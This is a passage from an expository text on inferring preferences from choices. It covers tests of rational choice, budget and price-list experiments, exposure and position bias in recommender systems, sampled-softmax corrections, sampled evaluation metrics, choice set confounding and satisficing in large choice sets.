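In *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, Bronars (1987) proposed measuring the problem by simulating shoppers who spend their whole budget but choose at random. The test's *power* is the share of these simulated data sets that violate the axiom (R Documentation, *bronars*).

For the two weeks with swapped prices, the budget lines cross where x and y are both 3.33. A violation occurs only if each week's purchase lies in the third of that week's line that she could also have afforded in the other week. If random shoppers are equally likely to choose any point on a line, a ninth of them will commit a violation. The test's power is therefore only 11%, so passing it is very weak evidence that someone has consistent preferences.

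Random choice is not always the right comparison for judging how well an experiment can detect inconsistency. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh discuss an experiment in which people divided money between themselves and someone else, and under 10% of the subjects' choices violated GARP. The choices clustered near the points where the budget lines crossed, so the design was better at detecting inconsistency than the few violations might suggest.

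Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that a consumer chooses randomly and rejecting it only if her choices are consistent enough. A shopper's choices from budgets that never cross would then no longer count as evidence for rational choice.

### Fifty budgets per person

In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) gave 93 students and staff at Berkeley a much more powerful test. In each of 50 rounds, a subject saw a budget line on a screen and clicked on a point that divided tokens between two accounts. The computer then picked one account at random, and the subject earned the tokens in it if that round was the one selected for payment. The lines varied randomly in slope and position, so they crossed often.

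The researchers also simulated 25,000 random choosers on designs with 10, 25 and 50 budgets.

| Budgets per person | Random choosers with no violation | With an index above 0.95 | With an index above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2% | 37.3% | 50.6% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 14.3% | 28.9% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |

With 10 budgets, a researcher who accepted an index above 0.90 would classify half of the random choosers as roughly rational. With 50 budgets, only 12 of the 25,000 random choosers scored above 0.90, and the average for all 25,000 was 0.60. Most of the real subjects scored close to 1, and only nine of the 93 scored below 0.80. Most of them therefore behaved nearly as if they were maximising some utility function, which chance explains very poorly.

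The functions differed a lot between people. One subject put almost equal numbers of tokens in both accounts whatever the prices, which guarantees almost the same payoff either way. Another spent almost equal amounts of money on both, as the logarithmic formula predicts when a is 1/2, and was the only subject to follow that formula precisely. A learner that applied the formula to everyone would have calculated an exact value of a from each person's first choice, and nearly all of these values would have been misleading.

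More flexible formulas can mislead too. Choi and colleagues fitted a formula with two parameters, one for risk aversion and one for a kink in the indifference curve at equal payoffs. The kink allows for people who especially dislike ending up with the worse of two outcomes. For the subject with logarithmic preferences, a few stray choices produced a kink in the fitted curve that the researchers call "spurious". According to the estimate, he would hold equal numbers of tokens at any price ratio between about 0.61 and 1.64, whereas a person with logarithmic preferences does so only when the prices are equal.

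The researchers estimated preferences for 80 people, and the estimates for 56 of them included a kink at equal payoffs. If those kinks are real, many single choices are less informative than the cheese example suggests. The marginal rate of substitution jumps at a kink, so when someone picks equal payoffs, we learn only that the price ratio falls somewhere within that jump.

In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested each subject's choices against all the axioms of expected utility theory, without assuming a formula. For the vast majority of subjects, violations of the independence axiom, which rival theories usually relax, were small compared with violations of more basic requirements, such as ranking options consistently. Any rival formula that keeps those basic requirements would therefore probably leave much of the misfit unexplained.

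### Budgets compared with lists of pairs

Economists who study patience have compared budget choices directly with pairwise ones. The traditional tool, a *multiple price list*, is a series of pairwise choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The row where a person switches from one to the other gives a range for how much she discounts the future. In a *convex time budget*, she can also take part of the money soon and the rest later. *Measuring time preferences* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger, 2015) describes the price list as giving an inequality and the budget as giving an equality, because splitting the money shows the exact rate at which she trades sooner money for later money.

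The researchers gave 64 undergraduates both kinds of question and analyzed the answers of 58. Each budget offered six ways to divide the money. For the price lists, the researchers added questions about gambles, because a choice between two payments can't separate impatience from *curvature*, how quickly extra money loses its value to a person. They estimated each person's preferences with each method, then used each set of estimates to predict that person's choices under both methods.

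| Source of the estimates | Budget choices predicted correctly | List choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | 75% | 86% |
| Price lists and gambles | 16% | 89% |

Estimates from the budgets predicted the list choices almost as well as the lists' own estimates did. Estimates from the lists predicted the budget choices about as well as picking one of the six divisions at random. Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger also asked people for the smallest early payment they would accept in place of $25 later. Only the predictions from the budgets were significantly correlated with these answers.

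The larger number of options in a budget than in a pair doesn't fully explain this. The list method estimated curvature from gambles, and people may treat risk differently from delay. Someone with the curvature estimated from gambles would accept $5.67 for certain in place of an even chance of $20 or nothing, while someone with the curvature estimated from budgets would want $9.62. The list method did far better when the task was to predict choices between gambles.

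People also rarely used the extra options. In this study, 88% of budget choices were at a corner, with all the money soon or all of it later, and 35 of the 58 people never chose anything else. A corner choice provides only an inequality, as a pairwise comparison does. *Identifying Time Preferences With Experiments* (Harrison, Lau and Rutström, 2013) had argued that the methods of an earlier convex-budget study explained the average choice without accounting for how many people chose corners. Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger's utility formula cannot produce an exact corner choice if it has any curvature. For one of their estimation methods, they replaced payments of $0 with one cent so that the logarithms would exist, though they checked the results with other methods.

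They reply that a corner choice on a budget is still more informative than the same choice on a list. Suppose a person can have $16 soon, $20 later, or any mixture at the same rate, such as $8 soon and $10 later. If she is perfectly patient but her utility from each payment is its square root, she will take the $20 over the $16 when those are the only options, since 4.47 is more than 4. She will prefer the mixture when it is available, because √8 + √10 is 5.99. Someone who takes the full $20 from the budget therefore can't have utility that curved, whereas someone who takes it from the pair might. This is a good answer to the claim that corners are uninformative, but it doesn't show that estimates based on them are precise.

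The method can also change a study's conclusion. An experiment with convex budgets found that people apply one utility function to guaranteed payments and another to risky ones. Cheung (2013), in *On the Elicitation of Time Preference under Conditions of Risk*, found that this effect disappeared completely when he used a price list.

### Recovering a preference from finite data

With enough pairwise comparisons, a learner may be able to recover someone's whole preference without assuming a formula for it. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) model an experimenter who asks a subject to choose between pairs of options and, after each answer, picks any preference that fits all the answers so far. They prove that, under three main conditions, the experimenter's guesses converge on a single preference, which is the subject's own if the subject's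 choices follow a preference.

- The options in her questions must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and she must eventually ask about every pair of the options she uses.
- The preferences she considers must be *locally strict*. If Bob likes x at least as much as y, there must be options very close to x and y between which his preference is strict. Without this condition, Alice could explain any set of answers by supposing that Bob is indifferent between everything.
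- The set of preferences she considers must be *closed*, so that a sequence of them can't converge on a preference outside the set.

The result fails without the last condition. Suppose the options are numbers from 0 to 1, Bob prefers larger numbers, and Alice never asks about 0 itself. She could guess that Bob likes 0 as much as 1, and that his liking falls steeply just above 0 and then rises all the way to 1. If the fall ends below the smallest number she has asked about, the guess fits every answer. However many questions she asks, she can move the fall closer to 0 and never discover her mistake. Chambers and colleagues show that the problem is general. If Alice allows every locally strict preference, some of them will fit all of Bob's answers and yet converge on complete indifference.

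Alice can avoid this for shoppers with a mild assumption. If she considers only preferences that satisfy a weak form of transitivity and under which more of every good is strictly better, both conditions on preferences hold. She can then recover the shopper's tastes without knowing whether the logarithmic formula, the square-root formula or neither is correct. Chambers and colleagues credit the economist Andreu Mas-Colell with a similar 1978 result for choices from budgets.

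Alice's estimate can also converge when Bob makes mistakes. Suppose she draws the pairs at random and he is more likely than not to choose the option he prefers. The preference that disagrees with the fewest of his choices then converges to his true preference, and Alice doesn't need to know how often he makes mistakes or which choices are hardest for him.

However, the number of questions required may be very large. Chambers and colleagues derive an upper bound on this number for lotteries over a fixed set of prizes, assuming that Bob follows expected utility theory. With three prizes, his preference depends on a single unknown number, like *a* in the cheese example. Even if his chance of choosing correctly is always clearly above one half, the bound grows with the sixteenth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 65,536. The bound applies to randomly drawn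 questions, and the number actually needed may be far smaller. In the noise-free cheese example, where the learner chose each pair based on the previous answers, halving the error took one more question.

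## What does it reveal that an option was not chosen?

Not choosing an option from a large set reveals very little. When a traveller picks one hotel from 1,000, a hotel they passed over may still be excellent, and they may never have looked at it. Refusing a whole set or a single offer can reveal more, because the person then turned down each option for one fixed alternative rather than for the best of many rivals.

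### One rejection among many

Suppose again that K hotels are random draws from a large pool and that the traveller weighs all of them without noise. The average percentile of a random hotel is 50%, so the K percentiles add up to K/2 on average. The favourite accounts for K/(K + 1) of that total, and the other K − 1 hotels share the rest. The expected percentile of a hotel she passed over is therefore

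(K/2 − K/(K + 1)) / (K − 1) = K / (2(K + 1))

| Options | Average percentile of a passed-over hotel | Chance that it is in the pool's top tenth | Bits from learning that it isn't the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 1.0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 45.5% | 3.9% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 49.5% | 9.1% | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 49.95% | 9.9% | 0.001 |

A hotel the learner knows nothing about is on average at the 50th percentile and has a 10% chance of being in the top tenth. Learning that it was not chosen from a set of 1,000 barely changes either number. On average, 499 of the 999 hotels not chosen are better than the pool's median, so a learner who counts them all as bad will be wrong about half of them.

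Together, the 999 rejections provide 9.97 bits, because a learner who knows every loser also knows the winner. But almost none of that information is about any particular loser. Noise makes a rejection even less informative. With normally distributed utilities and a precision of 1, the hotel that the traveller rejects from a pair is at about the 40th percentile on average, rather than the 33rd, as it would be without noise.

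### Refusing the whole set

A traveller who leaves the site without booking has chosen the outside option. If she chose without noise, she likes every hotel she considered less than staying at home. Suppose the learner knows that she prefers staying at home to 60% of hotels. Each hotel she refused is then in the bottom 60% of the pool, at the 30th percentile on average. This is true whether she refused one hotel or 30, but if she refused 30, the learner finds this out about all of them at once. If she had booked one of the 30 instead, the other 29 would be at the 48th percentile on average.

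The learner needs an estimate of how good the outside option is. Without one, it can treat staying at home as one more random draw from the pool. Refusing a single hotel is then like rejecting one of a pair, which puts the hotel at the 33rd percentile on average. Refusing 30 hotels is like picking the best of 31 options, which puts staying at home at the 97th percentile on average and each refused hotel at the 48th. The learner can infer that she was happy to stay at home, but almost nothing about any one hotel.

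A seller with many customers can measure how much they value a product by counting its purchases per refusal. In *MNL-Bandit*, Agrawal, Avadhanula and colleagues (2017) propose offering the same set of products to one customer after another until someone buys nothing, then picking a new set. If customers follow the logit rule and the outside option has a utility of 0, the average number of purchases of product i before the first refusal is exp(b·u_i). For the Harbour, with a utility of 2 and b = 1, this is 7.39 bookings per refusal. Because of IIA, the number is the same whichever other hotels are available.

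### Missing clicks

Recommender systems learn mostly from *implicit feedback*, the records of what people clicked, bought or watched. Unlike ratings, which include low scores, these records show what people picked but not what they disliked. As Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015) explain in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, many methods treat every unclicked item as one the user doesn't like, although in large systems the user never saw many of those items.

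Of the 1,399 hotels that the traveller in the Lisbon example didn't book, she considered and rejected two and scrolled past 27. The site never showed her the other 1,370.

Older methods give all unclicked items the same reduced weight, or train on only a sample of them. Liang and colleagues instead estimate two things separately: whether a user saw an item, and whether she would click on it if she did. Let μ be the prior probability that she saw the item and c the probability that she clicks on it if she sees it. If she didn't click, Bayes's rule gives the probability that she saw it as

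μ(1 − c) / (μ(1 − c) + 1 − μ)

Their model uses a normal density where this simplified version has 1 − c. Suppose μ is 50%. If she would click with 90% probability if she saw the item, there is only a 9% chance that she saw it and passed it over. If she would click with 10% probability, the chance is 47%. The model uses this chance as the weight of the missing click when it estimates her tastes. So if a Radiohead fan has never played a particular track by the band, the model assigns a high probability to her not knowing about it.

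The method matched or beat a leading earlier one on records of music listening, clicks on scientific papers, bookmarks and visits to venues. But the reasoning is somewhat circular. If the fan has grown tired of Radiohead, the model will tend to treat the tracks she doesn't play as ones she hasn't come across. Independent evidence about exposure helps. A New Yorker has little opportunity to try a restaurant in Las Vegas, so her not going there reveals much less than her not going to one in New York. Liang and colleagues got better results when they added information of this kind, such as the locations of venues.

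Libraries face the same difficulty. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) describes a "missing exposure denominator" in large academic ebook collections. A library may know that nobody opened a book but not how many readers came across it, so it can't tell whether readers didn't want the book or didn't notice it.

An experiment on the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, suggests that a missing click can mean the user never saw an option they would have liked. The platform's ranking model scores hundreds of videos for each request, and most of them never reach the user. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) saved the highest-scoring unshown videos for 30 days, then reconsidered those from categories that the user hadn't seen recently. Once users saw these videos, they watched them about as readily as the platform's average video. The number of new categories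 that users encountered rose by 3.5%, and views to the end of a video rose by 2.6%.

A learner that had counted those videos as rejected would have been badly wrong. However, the result applies to unseen videos that a model already expected people to like. When the researchers added random videos from unfamiliar categories instead, they found no significant benefit, so the fact that a video is unseen is not itself evidence that people would like it. The ranking model was also less accurate in unfamiliar categories, where it overpredicted clicks by 15%, compared with 4% elsewhere.

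### Position and competition

Even among items on the screen, higher-ranked ones receive more interactions regardless of how relevant they are. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (Islam, 2026) calls this *position bias*. The related *popularity bias* occurs when a system keeps showing popular items and under-recommends others that would suit the user.

The standard correction, *inverse propensity scoring*, divides each click by the item's *propensity*, the probability that the user saw it. Suppose 1,000 people visit a page with the Harbour at the top and the Market in the tenth row. The Harbour is seen by 90% of them and gets 180 clicks, while the Market is seen by 10% and gets 40 clicks. The raw counts make the Harbour look 4.5 times as attractive. Dividing by the propensities gives 180/0.9 = 200 for the Harbour and 40/0.1 = 400 for the Market, so the Market was twice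 as likely to get a click from someone who saw it.

The corrected number for the Market is less reliable because each click on it counts ten times. Its standard error is about 62, compared with 13 for the Harbour. If only 1% of visitors had seen the Market, about four would have clicked on it, and the estimate of 400 would have a standard error of about 200. According to *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025), a few heavily weighted clicks can dominate the estimate when users have only a small chance of seeing an item, but making no correction amounts to assuming that every user saw every item.

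Weighting cannot help with an item that the system never shows. This seriously limits large platforms, whose logs cover only what earlier versions of their software selected. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) developed a correction for this kind of bias in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction* and applied it at YouTube, where the recommender chooses among many millions of items.

An item can also lose clicks because of what appears next to it. Under the logit rule with b = 1, the traveller picks the Market 73% of the time when the alternative is the Airport and 27% when it is the Harbour. A system that counts clicks per appearance will underrate the Market if it usually appears next to the Harbour. In *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) treat both this *competition* and showing some items more often than others as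 sources of exposure bias.

A learner can correct for competition by recording every option shown and fitting a choice model, but the correction depends on the model. Krause and Oosterhuis compare the logit rule with the *exponomial* model, which assumes a different distribution of noise. Suppose the traveller picks the Airport over the Harbour 12% of the time, and both models fit those choices. When the Market is also available, the logit rule predicts that she will pick the Airport 9.0% of the time, and the exponomial model predicts 5.3%. If she follows the exponomial model, a learner who assumes the logit rule will mistake the Airport's extra losses for evidence that she likes it less than she does.

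Krause and Oosterhuis therefore estimate the shape of the noise from the data along with the preferences. In their tests on synthetic data, existing methods recovered preferences accurately only when they assumed the right kind of noise, while the new method did well with every kind tested.

### Grids and feeds

A user who doesn't click an item in a grid may not have seen it, may not want it, or may like another item more. A feed that shows one video at a time removes much of this ambiguity, because the viewer has seen at least the start of each video she skips. When she skips, she turns down a single video for whatever the feed shows next.

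The meaning of a skip therefore depends on how good she expects the next video to be. Suppose the videos are random draws from a pool and she judges them without noise. If she watches one video in five, she skips everything below the 80th percentile, so the videos she skips are at the 40th percentile on average. If she watches four in five, the videos she skips are at the 10th percentile on average. A skip is much stronger evidence of dislike when it comes from someone who watches nearly everything.

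Feeds also produce more data than grids. If she watches one video in five, each decision provides 0.72 bits, so 30 videos provide about 22 bits. A noise-free choice from a grid of 30 provides at most 4.9 bits. But her decisions in the feed show which videos are good enough to watch, while her choice from the grid shows which one she likes best.

Real skips are much noisier than this. *GISTBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models infer people's interests from their behaviour, notes that a skip may reflect momentary disinterest, fatigue with a type of content or the wrong context, so someone who skips several cooking videos may still love cooking. *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) contrasts such skips with explicit dislikes and describes user histories with hundreds of ambiguous negative signals. Watching can mislead too. In data from a video platform, *You Don't Bring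 Me Flowers* (2025) found that people sometimes flagged videos with long watch times as unwanted.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how TikTok's feed responds to different negative signals. They gave an automated account a history of watching cooking videos, copied that history to other accounts and ran each one through 200 more videos.

| What the account did next | Share of cooking videos in its feed |
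|---|---|
| Kept watching cooking videos | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The share for accounts that used "Not Interested" did not differ significantly from the share for accounts with no such history. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, "Not Interested" reduced the topic's share significantly more than skipping did in 10 runs and about as much in the other five. Some accounts then switched from skipping the topic to watching it again. In 11 of the 15 runs, they soon saw significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping.

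These results show how TikTok weights each signal, which may differ from what the signal reveals about a person. The skipping accounts skipped every video, whatever its topic. Their behaviour was no evidence that they disliked cooking more than other topics, so a weak response was arguably correct.

Users who want to send a clearer signal often do so. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants reported marking posts "Not interested", the most common form of explicit feedback in the study. Some found that platforms responded slowly or not at all. The study also identified nine implicit behaviours that people used deliberately to influence their recommendations, and 13 that they did not intend as signals. A learner that sees only the behaviour may not be able to tell whether the user meant it as a signal.

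### Sampling from millions of options

The logit rule divides by a sum over every option in the choice set, so a learner would have to calculate ten million exponentials to evaluate a single choice from a catalogue of ten million videos. McFadden faced a smaller version of this problem with housing, where a family may choose among a very large number of homes. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978), he solved it by keeping the chosen option, adding a few others and analysing the choice as if it had come from this smaller set.

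Let C be the full choice set and D the smaller set. The analyst draws D by some procedure that may depend on the choice, and π(D|j) is the probability of drawing D if the person chose j. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the person chose i, given D, is

P(i given D) = exp(V_i + ln π(D|i)) / sum over j in D of exp(V_j + ln π(D|j))

where V_i stands for b·u_i. The full set C has disappeared from the formula. McFadden proved that an analyst who fits this version gets estimates that converge on the true values, provided that any option in D could have led the analyst to draw the same D if the person had chosen it.

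If the analyst adds options completely at random, π(D|j) is the same for every option in D, and the correction cancels. The analyst can then treat a choice from 1,400 hotels as a choice from just the chosen hotel and nine random others. This works because, under IIA, removing options doesn't change the odds between the rest.

Other ways of drawing D require the correction. Suppose a city has 900 hotels in its old town and 100 near its airport, all equally good, and that travellers follow the logit rule. The old town will get 90% of the bookings because it has more hotels. For each booking, an analyst adds one random hotel from the other district, so every D contains one hotel from each district. Travellers booked the old-town hotel in 90% of these pairs. An analyst who omits the correction will conclude that old-town hotels are better by ln 9, or about 2.2, units of utility.

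The correction removes the difference. If the traveller booked the old-town hotel, the analyst had a 1 in 100 chance of adding that particular airport hotel. If she booked the airport hotel, the analyst had a 1 in 900 chance of adding that particular old-town hotel. The correction terms therefore differ by ln 9, which accounts for the whole difference.

Economists still sometimes overlook this correction. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, points out that a 2021 survey left it out and stated that any subset of the true consideration set would do. He shows that this holds only in special cases.

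### Popular items as negatives

In machine learning, Yoshua Bengio and Jean-Sébastien Senécal (2003) arrived at a similar correction while training a model to predict the next word. They compared the correct word with a sample of others to avoid summing over the whole vocabulary. Recommender systems now use the same method, called *sampled softmax*. The sampled items are called *negatives*, although the user may never have seen or rejected them.

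The training data can supply negatives with little extra computation. Systems process examples in batches, and each example pairs a user with an item that the user chose. For any one user, the items that others in the batch chose can serve as *in-batch negatives*. But popular items appear in more batches, so training pushes their scores down more often.

Suppose a traveller would book a famous hotel 10% of the time and a small guesthouse 1% of the time. Among all travellers, the famous hotel gets 10% of bookings and the guesthouse 0.1%, and they make up the same shares of the in-batch negatives. Without a correction, the model learns a score for each hotel whose exponential is proportional to the traveller's probability of booking it divided by its share of the negatives.

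| | Famous hotel | Guesthouse |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability of booking | 10% | 1% |
| Share of the negatives | 10% | 0.1% |
| Relative weight learned without the correction | 1 | 10 |
| Relative weight learned with the correction | 10 | 1 |

She is ten times as likely to book the famous hotel as the guesthouse, but the uncorrected model gives the guesthouse a score ten times higher. The scores reflect how unusual her tastes are rather than what she would book.

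The *logQ correction* subtracts ln Q from each item's score during training, where Q is the probability of drawing the item as a negative. This is another form of McFadden's correction. If j is the chosen item, the probability of drawing the other items in D is the product of their Qs, which equals the product for all of D divided by Q(j). So ln π(D|j) is −ln Q(j) plus a constant that cancels. −ln Q is 2.3 for the famous hotel and 6.9 for the guesthouse. *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations* (2019) applied a correction for sampling bias to YouTube recommendations from a corpus of tens of millions of videos.

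Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) tested the correction in *Correcting the LogQ Correction*, using data from a music platform with more than 300 billion recorded interactions. Without the correction, the model's top 1,000 suggestions included 31% of what users consumed the next day. The share rose to 43% with the correction, and to 46% with a refined version that accounts for the chosen item always being in the set rather than drawn at random. The benefit varied by dataset. With in-batch negatives, the standard correction raised a similar measure from 9.5% to 17.0% on a dataset of video games, but only from 38.4% to 38.9% on one of films.

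The correction removes only the bias that comes from the learner's own sampling. It recovers what the model would have learned from the whole catalogue, but that calculation still assumes the user could have chosen any item in it. If a site shows the famous hotel to everyone and the guesthouse to almost nobody, the corrected model will still overestimate users' preference for the hotel because more of them saw it. *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026), which proposes a way to select better negatives, also cautions against interpreting them as products that a customer dislikes.

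### Testing recommenders on a sample

Researchers often use sampling to test recommender systems as well. They hide an item that a user chose, have the system rank it among the alternatives, and give the system a higher score the closer the item is to the top. To save time, many researchers rank the item against only about 100 random items instead of the whole catalogue.

*On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene and Rendle, 2021) shows that this can reverse the results. It compares three hypothetical recommenders on five hidden items in a catalogue of 10,000. Each recommender's score is the average of 1 divided by the rank it gives each hidden item.

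| Recommender | Ranks of the five hidden items | Score on all 10,000 items | Average score with 99 random alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 |

C is clearly the best on the full catalogue because it ranks one hidden item second, where a user would probably see it, but it comes last on the sample. An item ranked 100th has 99 items above it, and a random sample of 99 alternatives includes about one of them on average. That item therefore comes first in the sample 37% of the time, even though no user would scroll far enough to find it. Beating 99 random items is too easy a test to distinguish an excellent recommendation from a decent one.

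Repeating the test with new samples doesn't remove the bias. Krichene and Rendle tested real recommenders on film ratings and found that sampling could make the worst system look like the best. Using the rank in the sample to estimate the rank in the full catalogue reduces the bias but makes the results noisier. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) also found that sampling changes the order of the systems, and that larger samples agree better with the full ranking.

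### When the options depend on the person

The formula for a passed-over hotel assumes that the site picks hotels at random, but a good booking site shows people hotels it predicts they will like. Suppose it shows the traveller 30 random hotels from the 5% that suit her best. A hotel she passes over is, on average, at the 48th percentile of that top 5%, or about the 97th percentile of the whole pool. Her rejection still shows she prefers the hotel she booked, but a learner who counts the rejected hotel as a bad match will be wrong.

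Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson call the general problem *choice set confounding* (*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, 2021). It arises when people's preferences differ and the options they see depend on those preferences. In their example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog a quarter of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog three quarters of the time. Nobody's chance of choosing a dog changes when fish are also available. But three quarters of cat people see only cats and dogs, while three quarters of dog people see cats, dogs and fish.

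The set that includes fish goes mostly to people who already liked dogs. An analyst who doesn't know which people these are will find that people choose a dog 50% of the time without fish and 70% of the time with fish, so adding fish will seem to make dogs more attractive. If everyone saw the same options, 62.5% would choose a dog with or without fish.

Something similar may have happened with two surveys of travel in San Francisco, which researchers often use to show that the available options change people's preferences. The people who prepared the data inferred each respondent's options from personal details, for example by including walking only if the destination was less than four miles away. When Tomlinson and colleagues accounted for respondents' characteristics, the apparent effect of the options on preferences was no longer statistically significant.

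One remedy is to weight each choice by the inverse of the probability that this kind of person would see that set of options. Choices from sets that the system rarely shows to such a person then count for more, and the weighted data resemble choices from randomly assigned sets. The method works only if every kind of person has some chance of seeing every set and the analyst knows which characteristics determine who sees what.

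Tomlinson and colleagues applied this method to hotel bookings on Expedia, using details of each search such as the number of adults and children. After the weighting, high prices appeared to put people off much less than before. They attribute this to Expedia already showing people hotels with roughly the location and star rating they want, so people choose among those by price. If people were choosing from a random set of hotels, location and quality would probably matter more. In simulations, the weighting improved the logit model's predictions of choices from random sets. They couldn't check the corrected Expedia estimates this way because they had no record of what customers would have booked from random sets of hotels.

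## Do people choose differently when there are many options?

People with the same tastes often choose differently from a large set than from a small one. In studies where researchers know what each option is worth, people miss the best one more often as the set grows, largely because they stop looking once they find something good enough. But a larger set also contains different options, and that alone can explain some apparent changes in behaviour, such as a greater appetite for risk.

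### Stopping at something good enough

To tell whether someone has missed the best option, a researcher has to know what every option is worth to that person. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) solved this problem by making each option a sum written in words, such as "four plus eight minus three plus two", that was worth its total in dollars. Twenty-two undergraduates made 657 choices from sets of 10, 20 or 40 sums, with no time limit. At the end, they received the value of their choices in two randomly drawn rounds.

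| Options | Operations per sum | Missed the best option | Average loss | Estimated stopping level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $0.41 | $10.05 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $1.10 | $11.73 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $2.30 | $16.38 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $1.69 | $8.41 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | $4.00 | $8.39 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $7.12 | $10.39 |

With short sums, the students probably still earned more from the sets of 40 than from the sets of ten, even though they missed the best option more often. The values came from a distribution in which the best of ten sums is worth about $12 on average and the best of 40 about $17, while the average loss was only $1.89 greater in the larger sets.

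The students might have worked out every sum and made mistakes, or they might not have looked at them all. To find out which, Caplin and colleagues ran a second experiment with 76 students, who could change their selection at any time. The computer paid them for whichever sum they had selected at a random moment, so they had a reason to switch as soon as they found a better one. With 40 long sums, they finished on the best option only about a fifth of the time. But 86% of their selections were consistent with always switching to a better sum. If arithmetic mistakes had caused most of the misses, the students would have switched to worse sums much more often.

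This behaviour fits *satisficing*, which Herbert Simon described in 1955. A satisficer examines options one at a time and stops at the first one above some fixed level. With the levels that Caplin and colleagues estimated in the second experiment, this rule correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short, and 78% when they were long. Someone who decided at random whether to stop would match the rule half the time. Students who found a valuable sum early also stopped early, which they wouldn't have done if they had searched for a fixed time.

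In standard search theory, the best stopping level r is the one at which

average of max(z − r, 0) = c

where z is the value of the next option and c is the cost in effort of working it out. The left side is the average gain from looking at one more option. The number of options doesn't appear in the formula, so the stopping level should be the same for 10 options as for 40.

With short sums, however, the students' level rose from $10.05 in the sets of ten to $16.38 in the sets of 40. If they were stopping optimally, they treated the effort of working out another sum as equivalent to losing about 32 cents in the sets of ten and 6 cents in the sets of 40, although the sums were equally hard. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have followed a habit from everyday life, where looking at more options when the range is large helps people learn what is available.

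A satisficer's choice is weaker evidence of her preferences than that of someone who examines everything. A traveller who books the first hotel that is good enough reveals nothing about what she thinks of the hotels further down the page. Her choice also depends on where the options appear. Just over half of the students in the second experiment tended to search from the top of the screen to the bottom, and these students did worse when the best sum was lower down. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked people's eyes as they chose from sets of different sizes. People were good at picking the best of the items they saw, but they looked at some parts of the display more than others, which biased their choices.

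When options are easier to judge, people may cope well with a large set. In *Choice overload and asymmetric dominance*, Infante, Sitzia and Sugden asked people to choose from five or 25 containers shaped like vases or drinking glasses, each worth an amount proportional to its capacity. Most people inspected nearly all of the containers, looking at each very briefly but returning to the valuable ones. When they had 25 to choose from, their choices were worth more on average and were more often in the top fifth of the set. The researchers also reported a provisional finding that people were more likely to choose a container if another one in the set was smaller in every dimension. Options that nobody wants may therefore help people choose by giving them something to compare the others with.

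### How consistent the choices are

Outside such experiments, researchers rarely know what each option is worth to a person. They can still measure how consistently people choose, by checking how well one set of tastes explains all their answers. Much of the evidence comes from *stated-choice surveys*, which ask people to choose between hypothetical options such as train journeys or conservation plans. Researchers fit a logit rule whose precision b can vary with the number of options K, for example

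b(K) = exp(d·K + e·K²)

If d is positive and e is negative, choices become more consistent up to K = −d/(2e) options and less consistent after that.

According to a review in *Essays on Choice Modeling* (Contu, 2013), *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods* (DeShazo and Fermo, 2002) used sets of two to seven options in one study and six to nine in another, and found that choices were least noisy with three. *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?* (Chung, Boyer and Han, 2011) found that five was best, using sets that Contu gives as three to 12 options. Another study in the review compared two options with three and found no significant difference. The evidence that choices are least noisy at some intermediate number of options is therefore fairly good, but that number seems to depend on the survey.

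As the number of options grows, choices may at first become more consistent because a larger set is more likely to include something the person clearly wants. Beyond some point, the effort of comparing the options probably outweighs this benefit.

People who choose large sets may also differ from those who don't. Burton and Rigby (2012), in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, let people decide whether to answer questions with three, four or six options. Thirty per cent chose six, and those whose earlier answers had been least noisy were the most likely to. A learner who compared the groups without knowing this could conclude that large sets make people more careful.

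A change in noise may not affect estimates of how people trade one thing for another. Suppose a learner estimates that b times the taste weight is 2 for a quiet room and −0.10 for each extra euro of price. The traveller would then pay 2/0.10, or €20, for quiet. If a larger set of options halves b, the estimates become 1 and −0.05, and the traveller would still pay €20.

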